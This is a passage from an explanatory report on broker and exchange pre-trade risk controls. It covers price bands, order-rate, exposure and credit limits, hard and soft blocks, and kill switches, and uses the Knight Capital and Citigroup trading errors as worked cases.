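Paragraph (d) provides less protection when a broker trades for itself. It prevents customers from controlling the checks, but it does not require the broker to prevent its own traders or programmers from doing so. Knight had exclusive control of its checks and still failed to put adequate ones between SMARS and the exchanges. For a broker's own systems, the rule relies on the yearly review, the chief executive's certificate and the threat of a penalty.

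### Rules in the European Union and for US futures

The European Union's rules for algorithmic trading are more specific. Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, lists the checks a trading firm must have, including limits on the price, value and volume of each order and on the number of messages the firm sends to a venue. The firm chooses the number for each limit, as in the United States.

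The regulation also requires a counter on repeated executions. Once a trading strategy has executed a preset number of times, the system must shut down until a designated employee turns it back on. Such a counter could have stopped SMARS early if Knight had applied it to the child orders.

The two systems largely agree on who controls the checks. A European firm that gives clients access to the market must put their orders through checks separate from the clients' own, and only the firm may set or change the limits. But the EU rules also apply to firms that trade with algorithms, and they require a firm to separate the duties of its trading desks from those of its risk and compliance staff, so they address a broker's own traders more directly than Rule 15c3-5 does.

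The market access rule does not cover US futures, as the SEC's staff confirmed in 2014. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates them, and in 2015 it proposed detailed rules called Regulation AT. These would have required trading firms, their brokers and the exchanges to run checks. Trading firms fought especially hard against a provision that would have let the CFTC inspect their source code without a subpoena.

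The CFTC withdrew the proposal in June 2020 and that December adopted three broad principles for futures exchanges instead. An exchange must have rules to prevent and limit disruptions from electronic trading, must put all electronic orders through its own pre-trade checks, and must promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. Under a separate 2012 rule, brokers that clear futures trades must screen customers' orders against limits.

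In 2010 the SEC considered giving exchanges the main responsibility for the checks. Some commenters argued that an exchange was in the best position to catch erroneous orders and would treat everyone's orders alike. The SEC welcomed exchange checks as an addition but made brokers responsible "in the first instance". This seems the better choice for limits on total exposure, because an exchange can see little of a firm's other trading.

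### The rule in 2026

Rule 15c3-5 is still in force, but in June 2026 the SEC proposed a small change to it as part of a larger reform. The reform would abolish the trade-through rule, which generally bars a venue from executing an order at a worse price than another exchange is displaying (*The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS*, 2026). The vote was unanimous (Gillison, *Wall Street regulator proposes to scrap ‘order protection rule’*, 2026).

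The two rules are connected because an exchange without the best price may send an order to another exchange that has it. The exchange routes the order through a broker, which Rule 15c3-5 exempts from most of its requirements. The order has already passed the checks of the broker that sent it to the first exchange, so repeating them all would add little. The routing broker must still check for erroneous and duplicate orders, since its own software could introduce a new mistake.

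Removing the trade-through rule would also remove the legal basis for this exemption, so the SEC would delete the exemption for shares and keep a similar one for listed options. A broker that continued to route share orders between exchanges would need the full set of controls, including credit and capital thresholds. The proposal would slightly widen the reach of Rule 15c3-5 without changing other brokers' duties.

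The SEC accepted comments until 17 August 2026 and received about 1,200. *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026) reports that Jamie Selway, the SEC's director of trading and markets, said in October that the trade-through rule would likely end in the first quarter of 2027. Until the SEC adopts the proposal, the exemption for routing brokers remains in place.

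## Limits on each order and on total exposure

The market access rule requires brokers to reject orders that appear erroneous or would exceed a credit or capital threshold, but it lets brokers design these checks. Exchanges offer brokers similar checks and publish the details. For example, the exchange operator MIAX (2023) describes the checks on its share exchange, MIAX Pearl Equities, and lists many of their default settings.

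Suppose a broker sends an exchange an order to buy 2,000 shares for at most $20.50 each when the best offer is $20. The exchange can check the order's price, size and value, compare the order with other recent ones, and add it to a running total.

### Price, size and value

A price band limits how far an order's limit price can be from the current market price. MIAX rejects an order to buy if its limit price is too far above the best offer, and an order to sell if its limit price is too far below the best bid. For orders priced from $10 to $50, the default distance is 10% or $1, whichever is greater. If the best offer is $20, MIAX would reject an order to buy at $22 or more. An order at $20.50 would pass, but if the trader left out the decimal point and typed $2,050, the exchange would reject it.

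The default percentage falls to 5% for orders priced at $100 and to 3% at $500. The dollar amount keeps the band from becoming too narrow for low-priced shares. Ten percent of a 50-cent share is five cents, so the band is 15 cents instead.

A price band can reject orders that the customer wants, usually because the band has not kept up with the market. FIA warns that this is most likely in turbulent markets and in products that trade rarely, such as some options. Some exchanges then widen the band, using a theoretical price if there is no recent trade.

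The band can also pass a mispriced order if the market price it uses is wrong. In October 2011, one of Knight's desks priced its orders from test data, and a band using the same data would have passed them all. FIA therefore recommends checking incoming market data separately, for example by measuring how long ago the last update arrived and how far the price has jumped. If the data look wrong, the system should block orders while staff investigate.

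Size is simpler to test. MIAX rejects any order for more than 25,000 shares unless the broker has chosen a different maximum, from one share to a million. The order for 2,000 shares passes. An extra zero would make it 20,000, which would still pass, but two extra zeros would make it 200,000, which the exchange would reject. The typical false alarm is a large order that the customer intended. The exchange repeats the test when a broker modifies an order, because a trader could otherwise enter a small order and then enlarge it.

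An order for 25,000 shares may be routine in a heavily traded company but enormous in a small one. MIAX therefore offers an optional check that compares the size of an order with the average number of the stock's shares traded per day over the past 20 trading days. If that average is 50,000 and the broker sets the maximum at 10% of it, the largest permitted order is 5,000 shares. The broker also chooses a minimum average below which the check does not apply, because almost any order would fail it in a stock that hardly trades.

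A maximum number of shares is also a poor guide to an order's value. At the default maximum, an order could be worth $125,000 in a $5 share or $12.5 million in a $500 share. A limit on notional value instead caps the number of shares multiplied by the limit price, which is $41,000 for the order in the example. A market order accepts whatever price is available and has no limit price, so MIAX uses the best price on the other side of the market when the order arrives. This is only an estimate, because a large order may use up the shares on offer at that price and fill the rest at worse prices.

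On MIAX the value check is optional and has no default, so a broker that forgets to set it has no value check there. FIA, by contrast, recommends that if nobody has set a size limit for a product, the system should reject every order in it. A trader would then complain about the rejected orders, whereas without this rule the system would accept orders of any size.

### Duplicates and order rate

An order can pass every price and size check and still be a mistake because the program has already sent it. MIAX counts an order as a duplicate if it has the same broker identifier, security, price, quantity and side (buy or sell) as the order before it on the same connection. The broker chooses how many duplicates within how many milliseconds will trigger the check. It also chooses whether the exchange then rejects new orders until that time has passed or until somebody asks for a reset.

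Trading programs often repeat orders on purpose, which complicates a check for duplicates. A router filling a large parent order may send several identical orders for 100 shares in quick succession. But a faulty program that changes its price by one cent each time sends no duplicates under this definition, however many orders it sends.

An order-rate check counts orders regardless of their contents. On MIAX the count includes new orders, changes to existing orders and, if the broker wishes, cancellations. The broker can apply the check to one connection, to several, or to all its trading on the exchange. A version that resets itself can also count orders in a single security. The check can trigger on a burst of legitimate trading after a news announcement, and it will miss a program that sends one very large wrong order every few seconds.

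FIA opposes a universal rate limit because market makers have to update their quotes in many products at once, so a rate that would be alarming from one firm is normal from another. It also insists that a rate limit should never block a cancellation, because that would leave a firm stuck with orders it was trying to withdraw. MIAX still accepts cancellations after its rate check has triggered.

The way a rate check responds when its limit is exceeded can matter more than the limit. Suppose a check accepts 100 orders each second and rejects the rest until the next second begins. The SEC's hypothetical algorithm, which sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million in two minutes, would still get 12,000 orders worth $72 million through. If the check instead blocked the program until a person reset it, only the first 100 orders, worth $600,000, would reach the market.

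FIA also recommends a counter on repeated executions, like the one EU rules require. It thinks the trading firm should set the maximum, because the right number depends on the strategy, which neither the broker nor the exchange knows well enough.

### Why limits on single orders do not limit the total

If the largest permitted order is worth V dollars and a program sends n orders, the total can reach n × V. At MIAX's default maximum, an order for a $20 stock can be worth $500,000, so 2,000 such orders can total $1 billion. If the maximum is lowered, the program can still reach the same total by sending more orders. Adding a limit of r orders per second restricts growth to r × V dollars per second, but the total still has no limit.

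Knight's router made trades of about 100 shares on average, and a maximum order size of 25,000 shares is 250 times that. Some of Knight's orders may have been for more than 100 shares, since one order can lead to several smaller trades, but the typical order would still have been well below the limit.

The table shows how each check would respond to Knight's failure and to two of the SEC's hypothetical errors: the typing mistake that turns an order for 2,000 shares at $2 into one for 2 shares at $2,000, and the runaway algorithm.

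| Check | 2 shares at $2,000 | Runaway algorithm | Knight's router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price band | Rejects | Passes | Passes most orders |
| Maximum size | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Maximum value | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Duplicates | Passes | Rejects if the orders are identical | Unclear, as the SEC did not describe individual orders |
| Order rate | Passes | Rejects if the maximum is below 1,000 a second | Depends on the maximum: about 1,500 trades a second in all, but only ten a second per stock |
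| Total exposure | Passes | Rejects | Rejects |

Traders can evade a limit on single orders by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones that each pass. A hard block is a check that stops an order and that the person entering it cannot override. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, says traders should not be able to get around a hard block by splitting the order.

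Routers legitimately split parent orders into smaller child orders, so ESMA wants firms to apply size and value limits to both. It says limits on child orders alone do not meet supervisors' expectations. When an automated strategy sends the child orders, the firm should also compare their cumulative total with the parent order to prevent loops. For a parent order of 10,000 shares, the software would reject the next child order once completed trades and open orders together reached 10,000. At Knight, this check would have stopped the router from buying or selling more than the customer had asked for on any of the 212 parent orders.

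The comparison must leave out cancelled child orders, because algorithms often cancel an order and send it again. A check that counted every child order sent would stop many normal parent orders before they were complete.

The same problem arises when a trader sends a list of orders as a basket. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London mistakenly entered a basket that was far too large, and the bank had no hard block on a basket's total value.

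### Calculating total exposure

A check on total exposure adds the new order to what the customer has already committed. The SEC did not prescribe a formula, but one that fits its description is:

completed trades + (open orders × chance of execution) + new order ≤ limit

The software rejects a new order if the customer's completed trades, the share of open orders expected to execute, and the new order add up to more than the limit. Suppose a customer with a $1 million limit has completed $600,000 of trades and has $500,000 in open orders, of which the broker expects 40% to execute. The customer now sends an order for $250,000. The total is $600,000 + $200,000 + $250,000 = $1.05 million, so the broker rejects the order. If the broker had ignored the open orders, the total would have been $850,000 and the order would have passed. The largest order the customer could still send is $200,000.

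One commenter on the SEC's proposal wanted brokers to count only completed trades. Brokers would have blocked new orders and cancelled open ones only after a customer's trades exceeded the limit. The SEC refused, because a fast program can commit far more than its limit before the broker has counted the first trades.

The weighting was a concession to market makers and other active traders, who cancel most of their orders. Counting all their open orders in full would greatly overstate what they are likely to owe. The SEC therefore allowed brokers to discount open orders using "reasonable risk management models", provided they keep checking that the models are accurate.

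This makes the limit less strict than it appears. If all the open orders in the example execute, completed trades will total $1.1 million, which exceeds the limit even though the broker rejected the new order. A pre-trade check cannot prevent this, because the orders that cause it have already passed it. The broker would have to cancel some of those orders.

The estimate is also least reliable during a malfunction. It is based on the customer's past trading, when perhaps 40% of orders executed, but a faulty program may price its orders so that nearly all of them do. Counting open orders in full, as FIA recommends, avoids this problem. In the example, the total would be $1.35 million, and the check would have blocked the customer well before the new order arrived. However, the customer can then place fewer orders at once, or needs a higher limit to trade as before.

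### One limit shared by several servers or exchanges

The test can fail when several orders arrive at the same time. Suppose a customer's exposure is $800,000, the limit is $1 million, and two of the broker's servers each receive an order for $150,000. Each server looks up the total, calculates that its order would bring it to $950,000, and sends the order. The customer's exposure is now $1.1 million. If eight servers, the number Knight had in SMARS, each received such an order, the exposure could reach $2 million.

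To prevent this, the software must reserve room under the limit before it sends an order. It looks up the total, tests the new order and adds it to the total in a single step that no other server can interrupt. In the example, one server raises the total to $950,000 and sends its order. The other then finds only $50,000 left and rejects its own. If the exchange rejects a sent order or the broker cancels it, the software subtracts it from the total. If the software waited for the exchange to confirm an order before counting it, both servers could again send orders that together exceed the limit, so EU rules require firms to include every order in their limits immediately.

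A shared total slows orders down, because every server has to read it before sending an order. A broker can avoid this delay by giving each exchange a fixed part of the limit. In the SEC's example, a customer with a $1 million limit trades on five exchanges, and the broker allows $200,000 on each. The broker can check each exchange's orders separately, because the five parts cannot add up to more than $1 million.

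This simplicity leaves the customer less flexibility. If it wants to buy $300,000 of shares on one exchange, the check there will reject the order even if the customer has done nothing on the other four. The broker is not allowed to raise that exchange's limit by drawing on the unused $800,000 elsewhere. The SEC reasoned that each check must operate as if the customer had already reached its limit everywhere else.

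### Gross and net limits

Brokers also have to decide whether a sale adds to the total or reduces it. The NYSE offers a gross limit, which counts both purchases and sales as positive amounts. MIAX offers both gross and net limits.

A net limit can miss an error if its purchases and sales happen to balance. A gross limit on the day's trades restricts activity more than risk, so it can stop a firm that is taking little risk. Suppose a market maker buys 10,000 shares at $20, sells them at the same price, and does this 100 times in a day. It ends the day owning nothing, but its gross total is $40 million.

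A gross position limit, like the one on Knight's 33 Account, lies between the two. It counts only the positions the firm currently holds, so the market maker's 100 round trips would leave the total at zero.

Until 2024, the NYSE's gross limit counted open orders and completed trades together. The exchange then added a separate limit for each after several requests from market participants, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2024). MIAX already had all three limits. A limit on open orders restricts how much could execute at any moment, but it doesn't cap the day's trading, because each order leaves the total when it fills. A limit on completed trades does cap the day's trading, but it counts each trade only after the money is committed.

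Clearing firms see a customer's trades across many venues, but only after the trades execute. DTCC clears nearly all US share trades between brokers, and its *Limit Monitoring* describes a tool that lets firms set net limits on executed trades. Leaving out orders removes the "noise" of millions of cancellations, but it also means the tool cannot count an order until it executes.

### How soon a limit would have stopped Knight

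Knight's router built up positions of $6.65 billion in about 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that pace, the $2 million limit on the 33 Account would have started blocking orders in about a second if Knight had connected it to software that could do so. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the value of its positions, and the same percentage loss on a $2 million position would have been about $140,000.

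The positions probably did not grow at a steady rate, and may have grown more slowly at first, because trading volume in the market kept rising until 9:58. If they started at a tenth of the average rate, the limit would still have tripped at $2 million, but after about eight seconds instead of one. Assuming steady growth therefore affects the estimated time much more than the estimated loss.

The delay in Knight's position data would have mattered more. PMON, the tool Knight used to watch its positions, ran late when trading was heavy. If a limit had used figures that were ten seconds old, Knight could have built up another $25 million of positions before the limit took effect, at a cost of perhaps $1.7 million. This is one reason to count orders when they are sent rather than trades when they are reported back.

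A limit for the whole firm would have needed to be much higher than $2 million, because Knight handled about a tenth of US share trading. If Knight had capped unwanted positions at $150 million, a tenth of its equity, the router would have reached the limit in about a minute at its average rate. A 7% loss on those positions would have been about $10 million. That would have been a serious accident, but Knight had survived one that cost nearly $7.5 million the year before.

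A net limit would have worked less well. Knight's long and short positions differed by only about $350 million at the end, so a net limit of $400 million might never have tripped. If both sides grew steadily, a net limit of $2 million would have tripped after about 15 seconds, with the gross position already at about $38 million.

These figures are right only if the software could identify the right orders to block. Because the 33 Account held positions from several sources, a limit connected to it might occasionally have stopped SMARS because of a problem elsewhere, and an unnecessary stop would have angered customers. Knight would have had to weigh that against the cost of letting the router run.

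### Choosing and resetting a threshold

A broker can choose a customer's credit threshold by starting from the largest loss the broker could accept. If that is $500,000, and the broker assumes that closing a mistaken position would cost 7% of its value, as it did at Knight, the limit should be no more than about $7.1 million. The limit should also be high enough for the customer's ordinary trading. If the customer's exposure has not exceeded $3 million in the past year, a limit of $4 million would leave room for a busier day and keep the likely loss to $280,000. A limit of $2 million would block trades the customer makes routinely.

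ESMA asks firms to document how they set their limits and to support the method with data. It wants traders, risk managers and compliance staff to set the limits together, since traders know what the business needs but have an interest in loose limits. Firms should also record how often each check rejects an order. Daily rejections may mean that the limit is too tight or that a program is malfunctioning, while a limit that never causes a rejection may be too high to have any effect. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* reports that FINRA's latest review found brokers setting unreasonable thresholds.

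A single total limit also allows a customer to put everything into one stock. The narrower thresholds that the rule requires "where appropriate" can prevent this. A fund with a $4 million total limit might also have a $500,000 limit for any one company, which would stop an error in a single stock at one-eighth of the total limit. When several limits apply to an order, MIAX enforces the strictest.

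When a customer reaches a total limit on MIAX, the exchange blocks new orders and, if the broker chose this option beforehand, also cancels open ones. Otherwise, open orders stay in the market, where they can still execute and add to the position.

A gross limit on the day's trades can also block an order that would correct a mistake. If a program has mistakenly bought $1 million of shares and reached its limit, the exchange blocks an order to sell them because the sale would add to the total. A limit on positions could let the sale through because the sale reduces what the firm holds.

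To start trading again, the broker must ask MIAX to raise the threshold above the current total, either by contacting the exchange's staff or through its website for members. The trading system cannot make this request with an automated message, so a faulty program cannot raise its own limit. The new threshold stays in force on later days until the broker lowers it, even if the increase was meant for only one day.

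A daily limit can miss purchases that add up over several days, because the total starts again from zero each morning. A program that mistakenly buys $900,000 of shares every day stays under a daily limit of $1 million, but it buys $4.5 million in a five-day week. Counting positions held overnight toward the limit would prevent this, but FIA notes that firms trading through several systems find it hard to work out those positions accurately by the time the market opens.

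### Why a limit on notional value does not limit the loss

A notional limit on positions leaves losses on short positions uncapped, and it can also miss a program that loses money repeatedly while its position stays small. Suppose the program buys 10,000 shares at $20.05 and immediately sells them at $20, losing $500. If it does this every second, it loses $30,000 a minute, but its position never exceeds $200,500, so a $1 million position limit would never stop it. A gross limit on the day's trades would, because each round trip adds $400,500 to the total. With a gross limit of $10 million, the program would complete 24 round trips and lose $12,000.

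A direct limit on losses can be unreliable, because a program that trades heavily can distort the prices used to calculate its losses. The Chicago Fed included such a limit among the controls that might have helped Knight, and FIA suggests daily loss limits for customers' accounts. But Knight's buying pushed prices up by about 4%, so shares it had bought early would have shown a profit at current prices while the router was still running. Its short positions would also have appeared profitable, because its selling pushed those prices down. Most of the loss became visible only when Knight closed the positions, too late for an automatic limit to prevent it. Notional value is a cruder measure, but price moves in the program's favour do not hide a growing position.

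### The case against relying on credit limits

FIA, the futures industry's trade association, says detailed checks on order size, price and short-term positions should be the "primary tools" for preventing accidental trading. It thinks regulators should not depend on credit limits to catch errors. Credit limits are meant to keep a customer from owing more than it can pay, and FIA wants brokers to apply them after trades.

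Its main argument is that no server can collect the data needed to work out how much credit a customer is using in the instant before an order goes out. A futures customer may trade through several brokers and have one of them clear all the trades. To calculate the customer's credit use, the clearing broker needs the customer's trades from every source, its deposits against losses, and its positions from the previous day.

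A credit limit may also be far too high to catch a mistake early. A wealthy fund that can afford a $1 billion position might reasonably have a credit limit that high. The runaway algorithm in the SEC's example could then send all $720 million of its orders without reaching the limit. A limit on the number of orders, or on the position in a single stock, could stop the same algorithm within a second.

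The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) assigns the monitoring of market and credit risk to post-trade controls. But when a firm gives clients direct access to the market, the regulation requires the firm to base those clients' pre-trade limits on the credit and risk limits it has set for them. The SEC's rule goes further by requiring brokers to reject orders that would exceed a credit threshold.

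FIA and the SEC disagree less than their terms suggest, because FIA also recommends a limit on positions during the day. The limit counts open orders, and any order that would exceed it is rejected. This is nearly the same test as the SEC's, but FIA calls it a "speed bump" against accidental overtrading and does not expect it to measure what the customer can afford. The practical difference is that a firm can base a program's position limit on what that program normally does, so the limit can be much smaller than the credit of the firm behind it.

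FIA's objection is persuasive against a broker that has only a large credit limit, but it does not show that checks on individual orders would be enough. Each check is designed to catch a particular kind of mistake, and Knight's router mostly sent small orders at plausible prices. A low limit on a single program's total exposure can stop a mistake that nobody anticipated, if the software enforcing the limit counts orders before they are sent.

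## Warnings, human monitoring and emergency stops

A low limit stops more mistakes, but it also rejects more orders that the customer wanted. Many firms therefore set two limits. An order above the lower limit triggers a soft block, a warning that the person entering the order can dismiss. An order above the higher limit triggers a hard block, which that person cannot override.

In 2022, the software used by Citigroup's London traders gave a warning if an order for one stock exceeded $50 million and blocked it above $2 billion, according to the *Final Notice* (2024), a penalty decision by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. Between those limits, the only check was the judgment of the trader, who might have just made a mistake. A mistaken order for $1 billion would go ahead if the trader dismissed the warning.

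In exceptional circumstances, the European Commission's regulation lets a firm go ahead with a specific trade that a hard block has stopped, if its risk management staff verify the order and a designated person authorises it. Overriding a hard block therefore requires other people's approval, whereas whoever entered the order can decide to override a soft block. *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the law firm CMS's summary of the 2026 guidance, describes hard blocks as mandatory and soft blocks as strongly recommended.

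### How a $58 million basket became $444 billion

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a UK public holiday, Citigroup's London brokerage received a request to sell futures on a global share index. To offset part of the resulting risk, a trader set out to sell a $58 million basket of European shares. The FCA later fined the firm over what followed, as did the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large brokers.

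The order screen had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million, the intended dollar value, into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion across 349 stocks, more than 7,600 times what the trader intended.

The trader did check the basket's total value, but looked at the one field that was wrong. That field normally showed the value at the previous day's closing price. A data feed was unavailable that morning, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

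At 8:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, 65 of them hard blocks and the rest soft. It showed only 18 lines at a time, so reading the whole list would have taken 40 screens. The trader could click "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and clicked the first without scrolling down.

The most relevant warning, at the bottom of the list, came from a soft block on baskets worth more than $100 million. A single failed data feed had undermined both the trader's own check and this backup warning, which showed "cannot be found" instead of the basket's value.

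The hard blocks removed 58 orders from the basket. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final window that showed the number of orders left (291) and their correct total (about $196 billion).

### How much of the basket got through

The orders went to CitiSmart, the bank's system for algorithmic trading. The trader had chosen an algorithm that would divide each order into small pieces and sell them over the rest of the day. The FCA traced the basket through each stage:

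| Stage | Orders | Notional value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
| Went on to CitiSmart | 291 | $196 billion |
| CitiSmart did not accept | 7 | $7 billion |
| Reached the algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| CitiSmart suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Remained free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The regulators quote different totals because they count at different stages. The PRA refers to $196 billion of orders generated in CitiSmart. The FCA (2024) wrote in its press release that controls had blocked $255 billion and that the remaining $189 billion went to the algorithm. The $7 billion difference consists of orders that CitiSmart did not accept because data were missing or markets were closed for the holiday. Size limits did not catch those orders, so $248 billion is the better measure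 of what the hard blocks stopped.

By the time the trader cancelled the basket, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million.

### Did the controls work?

The automatic controls stopped nearly all of the basket by value, and only 0.3% of it was sold. The hard blocks removed 56% before it left the order screen, and CitiSmart suspended another 37%, mostly, it seems, because the orders were generating too many messages. Neither control relied on anyone noticing the mistake. Citigroup's loss was about a tenth of Knight's, although the basket was far larger than the positions Knight built up.

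But the hard blocks caught so much only because the mistake was so extreme. The 58 orders they stopped averaged $4.3 billion each. If the basket had been a tenth of the size, those orders would have averaged about $430 million, and most would have been under the limit of $2 billion per stock. That limit allows a basket of 349 stocks to reach $698 billion, which is more than the trader entered.

A hard block on the basket's total value would have cancelled the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013, with a limit of $4 billion by 2022, but the bank had never introduced one in London. Citigroup also blocked orders above 95% of a stock's average daily trading if they bypassed CitiSmart's algorithms, but the London software had no such block for orders sent to CitiSmart. The FCA found that the 95% limit would have stopped every order in the basket.

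Another control was too loose. CitiSmart suspended an order if the stock's price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised the permitted move from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed the new limit for two years. On 2 May the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The PRA concluded that the 5% limit would have significantly reduced the amount sold.

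Within two weeks, Citigroup had added both missing hard blocks in London, cut the limit per stock to $250 million and returned the price control to 5%. The new limit on a basket was $4 billion, as in New York. That is nearly 70 times what the trader meant to sell, so a mistaken $3 billion basket could still pass if the trader dismissed the warnings. A lower limit would catch more mistakes, but the desk would need a second person's approval more often.

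The two fines totalled £61.6 million after a 30% discount for settling. Unlike Knight's fine, they exceeded the firm's trading loss. The PRA's £33.9 million share also covered weaknesses in the firm's trading controls going back to 2018, which the PRA had repeatedly raised with the firm.

The automatic controls also left $24.6 billion of orders free to trade for the rest of the day. Stopping those depended on people.

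### The teams watching the orders

The desk that normally monitored the bank's own algorithmic orders was on scheduled leave. It had been understaffed, with one job vacant for a year. At 8:48, eight minutes before the basket went through, it handed monitoring over to a desk that usually watched orders from outside clients.

Within six seconds of the basket's arrival, that desk's screen displayed 284 alerts, one for each order, because every order exceeded $25 million. The screen also showed that the orders came from a single trader. The person on duty did not pass the alerts on. When share prices fell, the desk answered clients' questions, telephoned other trading desks and searched the newswires for a cause, but did not connect the fall with Citigroup's own orders.

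A separate team watched for signs of disorderly markets. Its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, so the team missed most of what was happening. The team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, twenty minutes after the trader cancelled the basket. When nobody replied, it waited four hours before following up.

Grouping the alerts would probably have worked better here than the more obvious remedy of filtering them, because a filter can hide the alerts that matter. A single message showing that one trader had just sent $189 billion of orders would have been much harder to miss than 284 separate alerts.

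The trader found the mistake by accident after opening a risk screen at 9:07 to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The screen should have shown a long position of about $1.1 billion, but it showed a short position of $800 million that was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the basket at 9:10:30, about 15 minutes after entering it.

The algorithm sold about $100 million of shares a minute on average. At that rate, it sold a quarter of the total in the three and a half minutes between when the risk screen was opened and when the basket was cancelled.

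### Why people dismiss warnings

The law firm Linklaters' *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design* suggests that traders may have learned to ignore the software's warnings because it showed them in one long list that a single click could dismiss. An earlier incident supports this. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a warning that some orders carried a price limit, and sent the orders. The trader explained that the message often appeared because of problems with market data. This time the warning was correct, because a software update had mistakenly added limits to the bank's own trades. The orders took unusually long to fill, but Citigroup suffered only a minor loss.

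Dismissing a warning is usually the right decision if most warnings are false alarms. Suppose a trader sees 1,000 warnings a year and one of them points to a real mistake. Dismissing every warning unread is the right decision 999 times and saves a good deal of time, but the trader misses the one mistake the warnings were meant to catch.

Firms can measure how well a warning works by recording how often traders override it and how often those orders turn out to be wrong. In 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors found that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides were appropriate in its European share trading business. The bank therefore had little basis for deciding which warnings to remove, redesign or turn into hard blocks.

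The FCA criticised the design of the list, particularly for mixing hard and soft blocks and letting traders override warnings they had not seen. Better design would surely help, but it might not have been enough, because the final window was short and displayed the correct total of $196 billion, and it still did not stop the trader. A hard block would have stopped the order whether or not the trader read the warnings.

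That is true only if traders cannot change the limit themselves. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to the maximum value in a system that quotes prices to clients. Thirty-one of these were increases. All of them required approval from a risk committee, but the traders did not know this and never asked for approval.

### What a kill switch does

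When a block fails or does not exist, somebody has to stop the system. A kill switch stops a trader, a program or a whole firm from sending new orders and usually cancels the open ones. FIA sees it as a last resort for cases such as an automated trader breaching a broker's limits or a malfunctioning program sending unintended orders.

EU rules require a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its open orders immediately. This would help if a program had placed thousands of unwanted orders and then stopped, but it would do little about a router like Knight's, which would have kept sending new ones. Stopping such a router requires a switch that also blocks new orders, or someone to disconnect the system.

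A kill switch can be broad or narrow. *Emergency Controls*, from the trading software company CQG, describes a page where a user can cancel open orders by customer, account, trader, security or algorithm. CQG built the page to meet the EU requirement. A narrow stop leaves the rest of the business running, but it works only if the firm knows where each order came from. EU rules therefore require firms to be able to trace every order to the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible.

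The controls can be in more than one place. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a firm with several trading systems may combine switches and written procedures, as long as a single decision can withdraw all orders or any subset of them.

FIA recommends that both the trader and the person responsible for risk be able to use a firm's kill switch, which may be separate from the trading software. A broker can also cut off a customer, and the customer should not be able to reverse this. Exchanges should keep a register of the staff at each firm who may use the exchange's switch. The FCA's handbook also requires trading venues to be able to suspend a firm on their own initiative or at the request of the firm, its clearing firm or the regulator.

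FIA argues that a kill switch may be redundant where traders, brokers and exchanges all have adequate pre-trade checks. But it can be hard to know whether the checks are adequate. In January 2021, Citigroup staff turned off some checks in a router because another system already performed them. A software bug also turned off the router's checks for duplicate orders, price and volume, and nobody noticed for four months.

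In May 2021, the router began sending about 600 orders a second in a single stock. Citigroup's monitoring staff received no alerts, because the alerts would have come from the disabled check. The exchange noticed the orders at 14:27. A technology team at Citigroup asked a trading desk for approval to intervene, then cancelled the parent order by hand, which stopped the child orders. By 14:45, when the team finished, the router had generated 1,066,493 child orders. At 600 a second, about 60% of them came after the exchange noticed the problem.

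Even a quick human decision is much slower than an automatic limit. EU rules require monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds. If Knight's staff had received such an alert and stopped the router a minute later, the firm would have lost about $11 million at its average rate of loss, compared with about $140,000 under a working $2 million limit. A kill switch could still have saved Knight more than $440 million.

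### Open orders, hedges and the cost of stopping

A kill switch does not undo trades, and cancelling open orders can increase a firm's risk. Suppose a market maker has just bought $10 million of shares from a customer and has an open order to sell $10 million of index futures as a hedge against a fall in the shares' price. If the switch cancels that order, the firm still owns the shares, and a 2% fall in the market costs it about $200,000 that the hedge would have covered.

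Citigroup lost money in a similar way in May 2018, when an exchange's hard block stopped two linked orders. A client wanted to move 3.5 million shares to Citigroup from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell them at the same closing price. The exchange rejected both orders for exceeding its €20 million limit. Staff saw the alert about the purchase, split the order, and resubmitted 2 million shares in time for the closing auction. They did not see the alert about the sale until after the auction. Their purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The monitoring software had not shown that the two orders were connected.

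FIA suggests that a kill switch may block orders that increase risk while allowing orders that reduce it. The software then needs an accurate record of the firm's positions, which may be hard to establish during a malfunction. If the record is wrong, the switch could block a hedge and allow more of the faulty orders.

The same problem affects cancel-on-disconnect, a service in which an exchange cancels a firm's open orders if it loses the connection to the firm. After a serious network failure, this may be the only automatic way to withdraw them. But the exchange cancels only the orders sent through the lost connection. If a firm sends its purchase orders through one connection and its hedges through another, the exchange could cancel the hedges and leave the purchase orders open. FIA therefore wants the service to be optional.

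Stopping a healthy system also costs money, because the firm loses business and may disappoint customers. Let C be the cost of stopping when nothing is wrong, L the further loss if a real malfunction continues while staff investigate, and p the probability that the malfunction is real. Stopping is the cheaper choice on average when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, or

p > C / (C + L)

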